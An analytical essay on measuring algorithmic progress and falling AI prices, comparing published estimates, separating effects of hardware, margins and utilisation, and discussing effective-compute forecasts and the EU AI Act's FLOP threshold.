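As before, r, P and U are the rent for a chip-hour, peak throughput and utilisation. C is the number of tokens the task takes multiplied by the FLOP per token. M depends on the provider's gross margin, the share of the price left after paying for the computation. M is 4 at a margin of 75% and 2 at a margin of 50%. A provider that cut its margin from 75% to 50% would therefore halve its price without any technical change.

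A price can therefore fall because the task needs fewer operations, hardware costs less per operation, the provider keeps its chips busier, or the provider accepts a lower margin. Outsiders can usually make only rough estimates of the first two and cannot observe the last two.

We can roughly break down one fall in price using a table that Epoch AI published in March 2025. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By September 2024, Llama 3.2 3B scored 64% and cost $0.08, a 750× fall in price. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and the Llama model about 3 billion, so the FLOP per token fell by about 58×, which leaves 13× for other factors. If hardware price-performance grew 30% a year, it contributed about 2.1×. The remaining 6× came from some mixture of higher utilisation, lower precision and lower margins.

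On a logarithmic scale, the smaller model accounts for about 61% of this fall. Some of the rest came in September 2022, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3 itself from $60 to $20. It is unclear from the prices alone whether OpenAI was passing on a saving or accepting a lower margin.

### Estimates from 1.7× to 900× a year

Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of matching an older model's score fell by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the test and the score. The rate was 40× for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at the cost of running a whole benchmark, which it found fell 5× to 10× a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks fell 13× a year. A company blog post, CatalystNeuro's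 *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, gives about 30× for the year to August 2026, based on cost-per-task figures from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

Two studies by economists, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), found much slower declines. Both built price indices of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers, using a regression to estimate how the price changes at constant quality.

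| Source | Period | Unit | Models | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2021 to early 2025 | token | cheapest at a given score | 9–900× |
| CatalystNeuro | year to August 2026 | task | same level of capability | about 30× |
| Roodman | 2023 to 2026 | benchmark question | cheapest at a given score | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | benchmark run | best combinations of price and score | 5–10× |
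| Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | token | all paid models, weighted by use | 3.4× |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | token | all listed models with test scores, unweighted | 1.7× |

Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3× to 18× more expensive each year, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. These figures therefore do not show that users' bills are shrinking. On GPQA Diamond, once the regression holds the price of running the benchmark constant, the rate of improvement roughly halves among the models with the best combinations of price and score.

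The highest figure in the table, Epoch AI's 900×, has a weak basis. It appears to come from four models that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond between May and December 2024. The lowest price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens in those seven months, a factor of 62, and the 900× extends that pace to a full year. Epoch AI doubted that the fastest declines would persist.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest three reasons why their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's. The two more convincing ones are that they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark and that they counted the tokens each model used. The third is that Epoch AI's data include the unusual first years of the market. This doesn't explain the top of Epoch AI's range, since the fastest declines came in the most recent year of its data.

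### Fewer tokens for the same score

A price per token doesn't reflect changes in how many tokens a task takes. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, so a model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per answer.

Token prices can also rise while the cost of a result falls. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about an Epoch AI analysis, reports that one model needed 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, another model reached the same score with 5 million, 8.6 times fewer. If the later model had cost three times as much per token, an index of token prices would have tripled, although the cost of the result would have fallen 2.9×. The saving in FLOP could differ from 8.6×, because the two models may need different numbers of FLOP per token.

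Roodman's estimate is higher than the economists' figures in part because it includes such savings and tracks the price of each score from the date a model first reached it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75× a year at first, but only 4.7× a year two years later. An average over many scores therefore depends on how many of them were first reached recently. The rate also differs between tests, with prices falling 7–10× a year on game-based puzzles and 16–19× on mathematics.

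Zhu's index mostly misses the steep early phase because it averages over the whole market, where new models tend to enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, which is closer to Roodman's method. With the level set at the median capability of January 2025, that price fell only 1.6× a year. With the level set at the 75th percentile, it fell 2.3× a year. Seven to fourteen models had already passed those levels when the series began, so the steep phase may have been over. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task too, but the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the results are too imprecise to confirm or contradict Roodman's 13×.

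The two indices differ partly because Zhang and colleagues give more weight to models that customers use more. In the one subset where Zhu could test the effect of this, weighting by use raised the estimated fall in prices from about 7× to 22× a year (1.94 to 3.07 in natural logarithms).

All these estimates are valid only if equal scores reflect equal ability in old and new models. A cheap new model trained on the test questions could match an older model's score without matching its ability. Zhu checked the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale and found that six behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with such contamination. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated fall in price from 2.4× to 1.5× a year when Zhu did not allow for errors in the capability estimates.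 In the main version of the index, which does allow for them, the estimate dropped from 1.7× to 1.4× a year, a change small enough to be noise.

### How *The Price of Progress* arrives at 3×

Gundlach and colleagues go furthest in separating the effect of better algorithms from other influences on price. They took the token prices of each model's cheapest provider from archived Artificial Analysis pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens Epoch AI had used to test the model. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults.

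They then fitted the regression

log(price of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

where t is time in years and logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)). The logit reflects the fact that points are harder to gain near the top of a test. Going from 90% to 95% counts for almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. The yearly fall in price at a fixed score is e^(−β₂), so a β₂ of −1.67 corresponds to 5.3×.

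The main results use only models on the price-performance frontier, which excludes any model that was both more expensive and worse than an earlier one. Among these models, the price of achieving a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4× to 11.5×) and 11.7 on AIME, a set of competition math problems (5.3× to 25.9×). The estimate for SWE-bench is 4.7×, but the interval is 0.7× to 32×, so the data are consistent with no fall in price.

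The next step tries to remove changes in margins. Anyone can offer an open-weight model, so Gundlach and colleagues expect competition to keep its price close to the cost of the chips that run it. They repeat the regression for open-weight models alone, and attribute the difference to falling margins on the others. Finally they remove cheaper hardware, which they take to cut costs by 30% a year:

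| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price per year, all models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Fall in price per year, open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Implied effect of falling margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Effect of cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Remainder | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The paper interprets the remainder, about 3× a year, as algorithmic progress. On a logarithmic scale, that is 70% of the fall for GPQA Diamond and 48% for AIME.

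### Choosing only the best models

The estimate depends heavily on the frontier filter. Without it, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score on open-weight models fell by only 1.2× a year, and the interval includes no change. Adjusting for hardware leaves 0.85×, which would mean that algorithms had become less efficient. On AIME, the same calculation without the filter leaves 1.9×.

Gundlach and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that a cost-conscious customer will choose a model on the frontier, while many developers aim for other things, such as speed or abilities these tests don't measure. That is a good reason to look at the frontier. An efficiency gain is a reduction in the minimum resources a task needs, so a new model that is worse than its predecessors doesn't undo earlier progress.

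But the filter also makes chance variation look like a trend. Suppose nothing improves, and models with the same score have prices spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between $1 and $10. The lowest price would typically be about $3.16 after one model and $1.26 after nine. That would look like a 2.5× improvement, but it would come only from having more models to choose from. The true rate for the best methods is therefore probably below the filtered figure, though the unfiltered figure is too low for the reason Gundlach and colleagues give.

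The treatment of the price data pushes the estimate in the same direction. Gundlach and colleagues left out price increases, which they found were generally due to cheap platforms dropping older models. Leaving out increases but not decreases can only make the trend steeper. They also left out offers at a price of zero, which they believe were promotions. This is sensible, but a promotion at a very low price would have stayed in the data.

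Prices also fell much faster at some levels of performance than at others, which an average rate doesn't show. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score, the price fell 31× a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7× a year in the lowest.

### Are open-weight prices close to cost?

The open-weight step assumes only that the ratio of price to cost stays constant. If hosts always charged twice their costs, the trend would be the same as if they charged no margin. But margins on open-weight models may have shrunk as more hosts entered the market. If the typical gross margin fell from 60% to 20% over the 19 months of data, prices would have halved even with constant costs, and the method would count this fall of 1.55× a year as algorithmic progress.

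Epoch AI's price table shows an early sign of this problem. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the lowest listed price of Llama 2 7B fell from $0.20 to $0.13 per million tokens, and that of Llama 2 13B from $0.35 to $0.22. The weights did not change, so the FLOP per token could not have fallen. At the same rate, prices would fall by more than 3× in a year, as much as the whole remainder in *The Price of Progress*. Hosts may have accepted lower profits, paid less for chips, used fewer bits per number or run larger batches.

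Later prices suggest instead that new models themselves had become cheaper to run. Zhang and colleagues found that the prices of models already on sale fell by 14% a year on average, and Zhu found 7%, so nearly all of the decline came from new models. If margins and the cost of running a given model had been falling quickly, hosts could have cut the prices of existing models too.

This evidence is weakened by the fact that list prices don't follow costs closely. In Zhang and colleagues' data, list prices changed in only 3.5% of weeks, and the prices of existing models fell more slowly than hardware costs did. An old model also loses customers, which leaves its host with smaller batches and a higher cost per token. Sellers may also pass on their savings only for the models they want to promote.

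Margins are hard to estimate directly. In Zhang and colleagues' model of the market, a seller's margin is one divided by a measure of how strongly demand responds to price. If that measure rose from 2 to 4 because customers became more willing to switch, margins would fall from 50% to 25% and prices would fall by a third. But their main estimate of the measure, about 0.7 for a typical model, cannot be used to calculate margins because the formula requires a value of at least 1.

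### Which hardware improvements does the 30% include?

*The Price of Progress* multiplies each yearly fall by 0.7, assuming that hardware of a given performance becomes 30% cheaper each year. Its cited source is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would mean dividing by 1.3 instead. The GPQA Diamond remainder would then be 3.5× rather than 3.2×, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.

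A larger issue is that the trend seems to exclude the gains when providers switch to a shorter number format, since its rate is close to the growth of about a third a year that Epoch AI found for GPUs within a single format. A host that moved from BF16 to FP8 on the same H100s could get up to twice the output, and the method would count that as algorithmic progress.

Newer hardware data would not necessarily help. Epoch AI calculates chip performance per dollar by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 then scores about the same in BF16 (989 trillion × 16) as in FP8 (1,979 trillion × 8), so measuring in this unit also attributes the gain from FP8 to software. This convention is defensible, but the gain does not come from needing fewer operations.

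The trend also describes the purchase price of chips, but many hosts rent them. The H100s used in Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of GPT-2 cost $3.44 an hour each, and SemiAnalysis put the rate on a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025. These prices are for different rental terms, so the like-for-like fall was probably less than the 2× they suggest. A decline of 30% a year would explain a fall of about 1.6×, and anything beyond that would be attributed to algorithms. Hosts can also save by switching suppliers. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's relatively high margin makes its GPUs worse value, per unit of peak performance, than some custom chips such as Google's TPU v6e.

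Finally, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index shows that peak FLOP/s understates how much chips have improved for agentic work. The understatement should be smaller for GPQA Diamond and AIME because their prompts are short.

### Fewer operations or busier chips?

Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress in inference as a reduction in the operations needed for a task, but their remainder includes much more. Better kernels, larger batches and improved scheduling reduce the price by raising utilisation, and speculative decoding reduces it while increasing the number of operations. The remainder therefore combines the FLOP gain, the non-FLOP gain and any errors in the adjustments for margins and hardware.

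Utilisation may also rise without better software, because more traffic lets a provider fill larger batches, which lowers the cost per token. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models, handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026. Large providers probably had enough traffic to fill their batches already, so traffic growth matters most for small hosts and newly released models.

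The following calculation shows how sensitive the 3× is. It starts from the open-weight GPQA Diamond trend, and each row keeps the adjustments above it. The last two adjustments are assumptions chosen for illustration:

| Adjustment | Fall per year that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6× |
| Hardware becomes 30% cheaper each year | 3.2× |
| A move to FP8 doubled output over the 19 months | 2.1× |
| Hosts' gross margins fell from 60% to 20% over the 19 months | 1.3× |

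On a logarithmic scale, the share of the fall left for algorithms and software to explain is 77% in the second row and 19% in the last. The 19% is probably too low, since it assumes that every host got the full benefit of FP8 and gave up most of its margin. In the GPT-3 example, the smaller model alone accounted for about 61% of the fall.

*The Price of Progress* compares its estimate of 3× a year with an energy-based estimate by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found a 3.1× gain after controlling for hardware. Energy use does not depend on margins or chip rents, so it provides a check on estimates based on prices. But the 3.1× covers the whole period from 2023 to 2025, which is about 1.8× a year, whereas 3× a year would give 9× over two years. The conclusion of *The Price of Progress* implies the lower rate, since it describes the energy result as close to the 1.7× a year found for the weakest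 models.

The comparison isn't exact. Saad-Falcon and colleagues studied AI that runs on local devices, where a provider can't batch requests from thousands of users, so their result leaves out much of the gain in data-centre utilisation. But it still supports a rate closer to 2× than 3× for the part of the remainder that doesn't depend on the market.

Epoch AI has also found that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU trail the leading models by a year or less on several tests. Lower margins could not have caused this. A model that fits on one consumer card needs far less memory than the largest models, and usually fewer operations per token. The resources needed for a given score have clearly fallen a lot, although we cannot determine the exact rate from prices.

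### Distillation

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes most of the fall in prices at fixed performance to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model learns to give similar answers with far fewer FLOP per token.

If Byrnes is right, the FLOP gain in inference is real but depends on somebody having trained the large model first. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on a model that reaches a new level of performance, then distils it into one that costs a tenth as much to run. The price of that performance falls 10×, but the cost of first reaching it has not changed, and a rival without access to the large model's output might not be able to train the small one directly. The fall in price would then be no evidence of progress in training algorithms.

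The timing of price falls fits this account. A developer can begin distilling a model as soon as it exists, so prices should fall fastest soon after a model reaches a new score, as Roodman and Bye found. Zhu's index also fell mainly in a few months when new models appeared. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, account for 43% and 21% of the largest monthly fall, in September 2025. But DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, contributed most to the second-largest fall, so small versions of larger models don't fully explain the falls in price.

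Other explanations fit the same timing. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues mention both distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible reasons for the faster falls at high scores. Unlike distillation, mixture-of-experts designs don't require a larger model to learn from, and they make up much of the frontier at moderate and high cost among open-weight models. A developer can also train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which makes training less efficient but inference cheaper.

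Prices alone cannot separate these causes. A better test would compare small models trained with and without a larger model's output, using the same amount of data and the same benchmarks. Byrnes's view is a plausible explanation of the steepest declines, but "most" remains a guess until someone runs this comparison at scale.

### Price changes without technical change

Some price changes don't reflect changes in efficiency. Zhang and colleagues found that two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, became more expensive after launch, in July 2025 and August 2026, once customers had adopted them. These two increases were enough to make the usage-weighted price of existing models rise by about 11% a year. A temporarily low launch price exaggerates algorithmic progress, and the later increase should correct the error. *The Price of Progress* leaves out price increases,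 so it includes the promotional price without the correction.

Investors covering AI companies' losses has a similar effect. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's post, Nils Lehr objects that falling prices may partly reflect subsidies to users. A subsidy that stays the same share of cost would not change how fast prices fall. A growing subsidy would make algorithms appear to improve faster than they do, and withdrawing a subsidy would hide progress.

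Discounts usually bias estimates the other way. Many customers pay less than the list price through committed-use contracts, batch processing or cached input, which Gundlach and colleagues say is priced at around a tenth of the normal token rate. Zhu points out that most of these discounts do not appear in the public record. If they have grown, estimates based on list prices understate how fast actual prices have fallen. How much of that extra decline is due to better algorithms depends on the type of discount, because caching input saves the provider computation, while a discount for a large customer may only reduce the provider's margin.

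The cost of renting chips can also rise. 정 (2026), a Korean news report titled *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, cites figures from the compute-trading platform Ornn showing that the rent for an H100 rose 22% in a month, from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in early September 2026. Rents apparently rose because companies that could not get newer chips turned to older ones. Later that month, the cloud company Nebius announced that it was raising its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17–21%, as Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. Rents also fluctuate, and by mid-October the index of completed rentals that EconoTimes cites stood at $2.74.

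The September rents followed peak FLOP/s only loosely. A B200 cost $6.75 an hour, about twice as much as an H100, and had 2.3 times the BF16 throughput, so moving to the newer chip improved FLOP/s per dollar by only about 10%. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 but cost $4.56 an hour, or 39% more, because customers were paying for its memory.

The 2026 memory chip shortage also raises the cost of new AI hardware. When chips or memory get more expensive, AI prices fall more slowly than efficiency improves, so an analyst who assumes that hardware keeps getting cheaper will underestimate algorithmic progress. For example, suppose the price of reaching a given score falls 5× in a year when hardware cost per operation rises 20%. The gain from everything except hardware is 5 × 1.2 = 6×, but multiplying the price fall by 0.7, as *The Price of Progress* does, gives 3.5×.

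Something like this may already have happened. Zhu's index fell over 2025 but showed no clear decline from January to July 2026, and SemiAnalysis found that H100 contract rents rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. Higher rents may have contributed to the pause, but Zhu's estimate for those seven months is imprecise. New models account for nearly all of the earlier decline, so the pause could equally mean that fewer cheap, capable models entered the index during those months.

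## Which unit does a forecast or a rule need?

Forecasters usually multiply an efficiency gain by a projection of how much computing power developers will have. The product is effective compute, the amount of computation that methods from a reference date would have needed to match a newer model. If a training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP and its methods need a fifth as many operations as those of the reference date, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

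### Matching the gain to the input

The multiplication works only if the gain and the input are in the same unit. Over some period, let S be the growth in spending, H the growth in peak throughput per dollar, V the growth in utilisation and G the FLOP gain. The number of operations then grows by S × H × V, and the dollar gain is G × V × H. Effective compute grows by

(S × H × V) × G = S × (G × V × H)

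The left side multiplies growth in FLOP by the FLOP gain, and the right side multiplies growth in spending by the dollar gain. Each factor appears once on both sides, so the answers agree. In an invented example, spending grows 2× a year, hardware price-performance 1.3× and utilisation 1.1×, and the FLOP gain is 3× a year:

| Input | Growth per year | Matching gain per year | Growth in effective compute |
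|---|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | 2.86× | 3× (FLOP) | 8.6× |
| Peak operations available | 2.6× | 3.3× (time on fixed hardware) | 8.6× |
| Dollars spent | 2× | 4.29× (dollars) | 8.6× |

A forecaster who multiplies growth in operations by the dollar gain gets 2.86 × 4.29, or 12.3× a year. This counts cheaper hardware and higher utilisation twice, so the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.43 after one year and about 6 after five. The opposite mistake, multiplying growth in spending by the FLOP gain, gives only 6× a year because it leaves out the hardware and utilisation gains.

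The gain also has to describe the same activity as the input. Byrnes opens *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* with three well-known figures that seem to confirm one another, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is Ho and colleagues' estimate for pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The second is a guess by Dario Amodei, and its unit is unclear. The third is the 3× a year that Gundlach and colleagues derived from prices, which concerns inference and so is little help in estimating how far a training budget will go.

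### Amodei's compute multipliers

In January 2025 Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. In the passage Byrnes quotes, Amodei describes progress as a series of "compute multipliers". A multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes finds one of about 2×, and very occasionally finds one of about 10×.

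These examples are in dollars, and the multipliers include gains from running a model more efficiently on its hardware. Amodei adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. He contrasts the 4× with an earlier figure from his team, 1.68× a year (equivalent to Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months), which he says excludes efficiency and hardware. The 4× could therefore be a FLOP gain, a gain on fixed hardware or a dollar gain.

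With the growth rates in the example above, a FLOP gain of 4× would make effective compute grow 11.4× a year, while a dollar gain of 4× would make it grow 8×. After three years the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.9.

Byrnes suspects the 4× already includes double-counting. He argues that Amodei's description implies an improvement of at least 3,000× over seven years, but he cannot find one that large. He credits better learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla rule, with perhaps 10× since 2018. Methods that make long contexts practical might add more, but he doubts they add 100×. The remainder would have to come from faster kernels, lower precision and similar work, all of which can yield only limited gains.

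Some readers objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may have been lower in the past. The objection has some force, because if the rate had risen smoothly from 1.68× to 4× a year over seven years, the total would be about 790×, a quarter of Byrnes's figure. Byrnes doubts that progress was much slower in 2020, because there were presumably more easy improvements left to find then. Other readers had assumed that compute multipliers include better training data, which would make a large total easier to explain. Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording suggests otherwise. Without a breakdown from Anthropic, it is hard to say who is right.

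Byrnes gives two examples of how double-counting could happen. One is his imagined company whose utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, and then recovers. Suppose it goes from 10,000 chips to 20,000:

| | Chips | Utilisation | Equivalent chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| After the purchase | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| After the engineers' work | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

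The company's computing power has doubled, and that doubling already includes the engineers' 1.5× software gain. Multiplying 2× by 1.5× to get 3× would count the software gain twice.

One natural reply is that the engineers' work made a real difference, because without it doubling the number of chips would have raised output by only a third. Byrnes accepts this but would strongly prefer to count the improvement as "more compute". One can attribute the doubled output entirely to chips, or split it into 1.33× from chips and 1.5× from software, and both are correct as accounting. The split is more useful for estimating what would happen if the company had fewer engineers, or if AI systems did their work. Attributing everything to chips suits a forecaster who has data on chips and finds that utilisation stays roughly level from year to year, as it has in published training runs.

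In the other example, a company adopts a low-precision format that its new chips support, and its costs fall by a factor of 1.3. Whether a forecast counts this gain twice depends on the input data. Data that record each chip's peak speed in the new format already include the gain. A series of training FLOP also includes it, because faster arithmetic lets the same budget pay for more operations and an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. But a hardware trend that follows a single number format leaves the gain out, so a forecaster who uses one would have to include the 1.3× elsewhere.

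### Ten times a year, in training compute

Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year for software progress, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is much higher than Amodei's figure, although Ho's unit is narrower. He defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, which excludes faster kernels and cheaper chips. A forecaster can therefore multiply his figure by growth in training FLOP without counting hardware twice.

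Ho's definition also includes better data and post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. He thinks better data may account for most of the progress. So the choice of unit can't explain why his number is higher than Amodei's.

The evidence behind the 10× is weak, as Ho says. The pre-training estimates he collects have central values from 3× to 20× a year, with error bars running from about 1.1× to 300×. Many are based on the least compute any model needed to reach a given level of capability, which leaves only a handful of models per level. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around 5× less training compute. Extending that pace over a year gives a reduction of 5¹², or about 240 million times.

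Estimates that fit a statistical model to many systems at once have a different weakness. Ho's earlier work assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any time. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

A simple comparison suggests a figure lower than 10× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. Epoch AI uses the way MMLU scores rise with compute among GPT models to estimate a gain of 2–5× a year. Ho also notes that 10× a year would mean a million-fold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose algorithms do not look very different. A forecaster who uses his estimate should carry the whole interval through the calculation. Over three years, a gain of 2× a year multiplies effective compute by 8 and a gain of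 50× a year multiplies it by 125,000, a larger difference than any confusion between units produces.

### Progress with a fixed stock of chips

Some forecasters ask what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Better software would make the systems better at research, and they would then improve the software further, perhaps faster and faster. Building chips and data centres takes years, so this "software intelligence explosion" would have to happen mostly on existing hardware.

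The best unit for this question is running time on fixed hardware. When the number of chips is constant, a kernel that halves the time of a training run is worth as much as a method that halves its FLOP. Both let researchers run twice as many experiments. A gain measured in dollars would be misleading because it includes cheaper chips, which the scenario rules out. Forecasters need a separate estimate of the gain for inference, since it affects how many AI researchers the chips can run at once. FLOP would be an especially poor guide to that number because memory often limits how fast a model writes.

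A running-time gain can come from using fewer FLOP or from carrying them out faster, and the two behave differently in the long run. Byrnes points out that the gain from faster execution cannot keep compounding, because utilisation and bit-width have limits. The bit-width limit is tighter with a fixed stock of chips, since a chip is fast only in the formats its maker built in. NVIDIA's NVFP4 run on the B200 reached 1,850 of the chip's maximum 9,000 trillion FLOP/s, so better software could carry out the same operations at most 4.9 times faster.

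At Ho's rate of 10× a year, a 4.9× gain equals about eight months of progress. Anyone who extrapolates a past rate measured in running time should first separate out the non-FLOP part, because that part will soon run out.

The FLOP part has no such ceiling in a chip's specifications, but it may depend on growing compute in a less obvious way. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common test for whether progress would accelerate:

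r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

If r is above about 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and if it is lower, progress slows down. Ho points out that some estimates of r assume software progress of 3× a year and would rise if the true rate is 10×. The numerator of r, the natural logarithm of that rate, would go from 1.10 to 2.30, so r would roughly double.

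Some methods help more in larger runs. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design gives a gain of 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× at 10²⁵. If researchers discover it when runs are small and measure its benefit years later, most of the measured gain comes from growth in compute, which would not be available if the number of chips were fixed.

Davidson shows how a company could correct for this, again with invented numbers. Suppose the company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the usual calculation gives a gain of 3.3×. To simulate a fixed stock of chips, the company should instead train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5×.

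Davidson concludes that the correction is small because he guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much. In his example, though, the correction lowers the numerator of r by about a quarter, from 1.20 to 0.92. The estimates that Ho reviews lie on both sides of 1, so a correction of that size could move an estimate from above 1 to below it. Davidson asks companies to publish the data needed to calculate the correction.

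Experiments also use chips, so research could slow for lack of compute even if AI systems supply plenty of labour. Davidson (2026) observes in *Updates from METR report* that extra AI labour has already made progress about twice as fast without running into this limit. He takes that as evidence against the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but thinks bottlenecks could still appear later.

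### Who can afford a capability?

A government that wants to know when smaller companies or criminals will be able to train a certain kind of model needs an estimate in dollars. These groups benefit equally from better algorithms, faster chips and lower chip rental prices.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, and a group can spend $1 million. If the cost falls 2.5× a year, as it did for GPT-2-level models from 2019 to 2026, the group can afford it after about five years. An analyst who used only the FLOP gain for those models, about 1.7× a year, would predict nearly nine. Chip rents can also rise, as they did for much of 2026, so the hardware part of the projection needs its own error bars. For a group that already owns its chips, chip-hours are a better measure than rental prices.

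People who only want to use a model should look at its price per task. Margins and subsidies complicate estimates of algorithmic progress based on prices, but customers benefit from a subsidised price as much as from an efficient model. They may, however, lose access when the subsidy ends.

A forecaster who multiplies the dollar gain by spending also has to consider how one affects the other. In an essay published soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Epoch AI distinguishes two effects of better algorithms. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given capability. The "performance effect" is that large training runs become more worthwhile because each dollar buys a better model. Distillation mostly widens access. The new methods in DeepSeek-V3, which matched Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute, should also improve the largest models.

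Epoch AI therefore expects efficiency gains to raise total spending on AI compute, and notes that spending grew more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This could change, as the history of computers shows. Spending on them rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell as a share even though they kept getting cheaper. If the same happened with AI, a projection that held spending growth constant and added the full dollar gain would be too high.

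### Legal thresholds in FLOP

The European Union's AI Act uses FLOP to decide which models need the most oversight. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents, unless it can rebut the presumption.

The Act defines a floating-point operation regardless of the number of bits, so an operation in FP4 counts as much as one in FP32. The total covers work done before release to improve the model's abilities, including pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers estimate the total as researchers do, either by counting operations from the model's design, with the 6ND rule as an approximation, or by calculating it from chip-hours. The estimate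 should be accurate to within 30%.

The two methods can differ by more than that if a developer recomputes all its activations. A run that requires 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP then executes about 1.07 × 10²⁵. The first method puts this run below the threshold and the second puts it above, unless the utilisation figure leaves out the repeated operations.

FLOP has clear advantages for a law. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, and it does not depend on chip prices or kernel quality. A threshold in dollars would correspond to a different amount of compute whenever rental prices changed, and one in chip-hours would need revising with each generation of chips.

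The cost of reaching a FLOP threshold changes a lot. At September 2026 rental prices, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $23 million on H100s running in BF16 at 40% utilisation. On B200s at the speed NVIDIA measured in NVFP4, it would cost about $10 million, though a large run would probably be slower than NVIDIA's small test. Cheaper hardware and efficiency gains that don't reduce the FLOP count therefore bring more developers over the threshold.

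FLOP gains have the opposite effect. They let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those it was written for. At 10× a year, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ a year later. Across Ho's interval, that tenfold fall could take between seven months and 3.3 years. At Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.7× a year, it would take 2.3 years.

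Even at a single date, models with the same FLOP can differ greatly. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models matched two 2023 model families on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the compute. Byrnes suspects the data explains this, since Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books.

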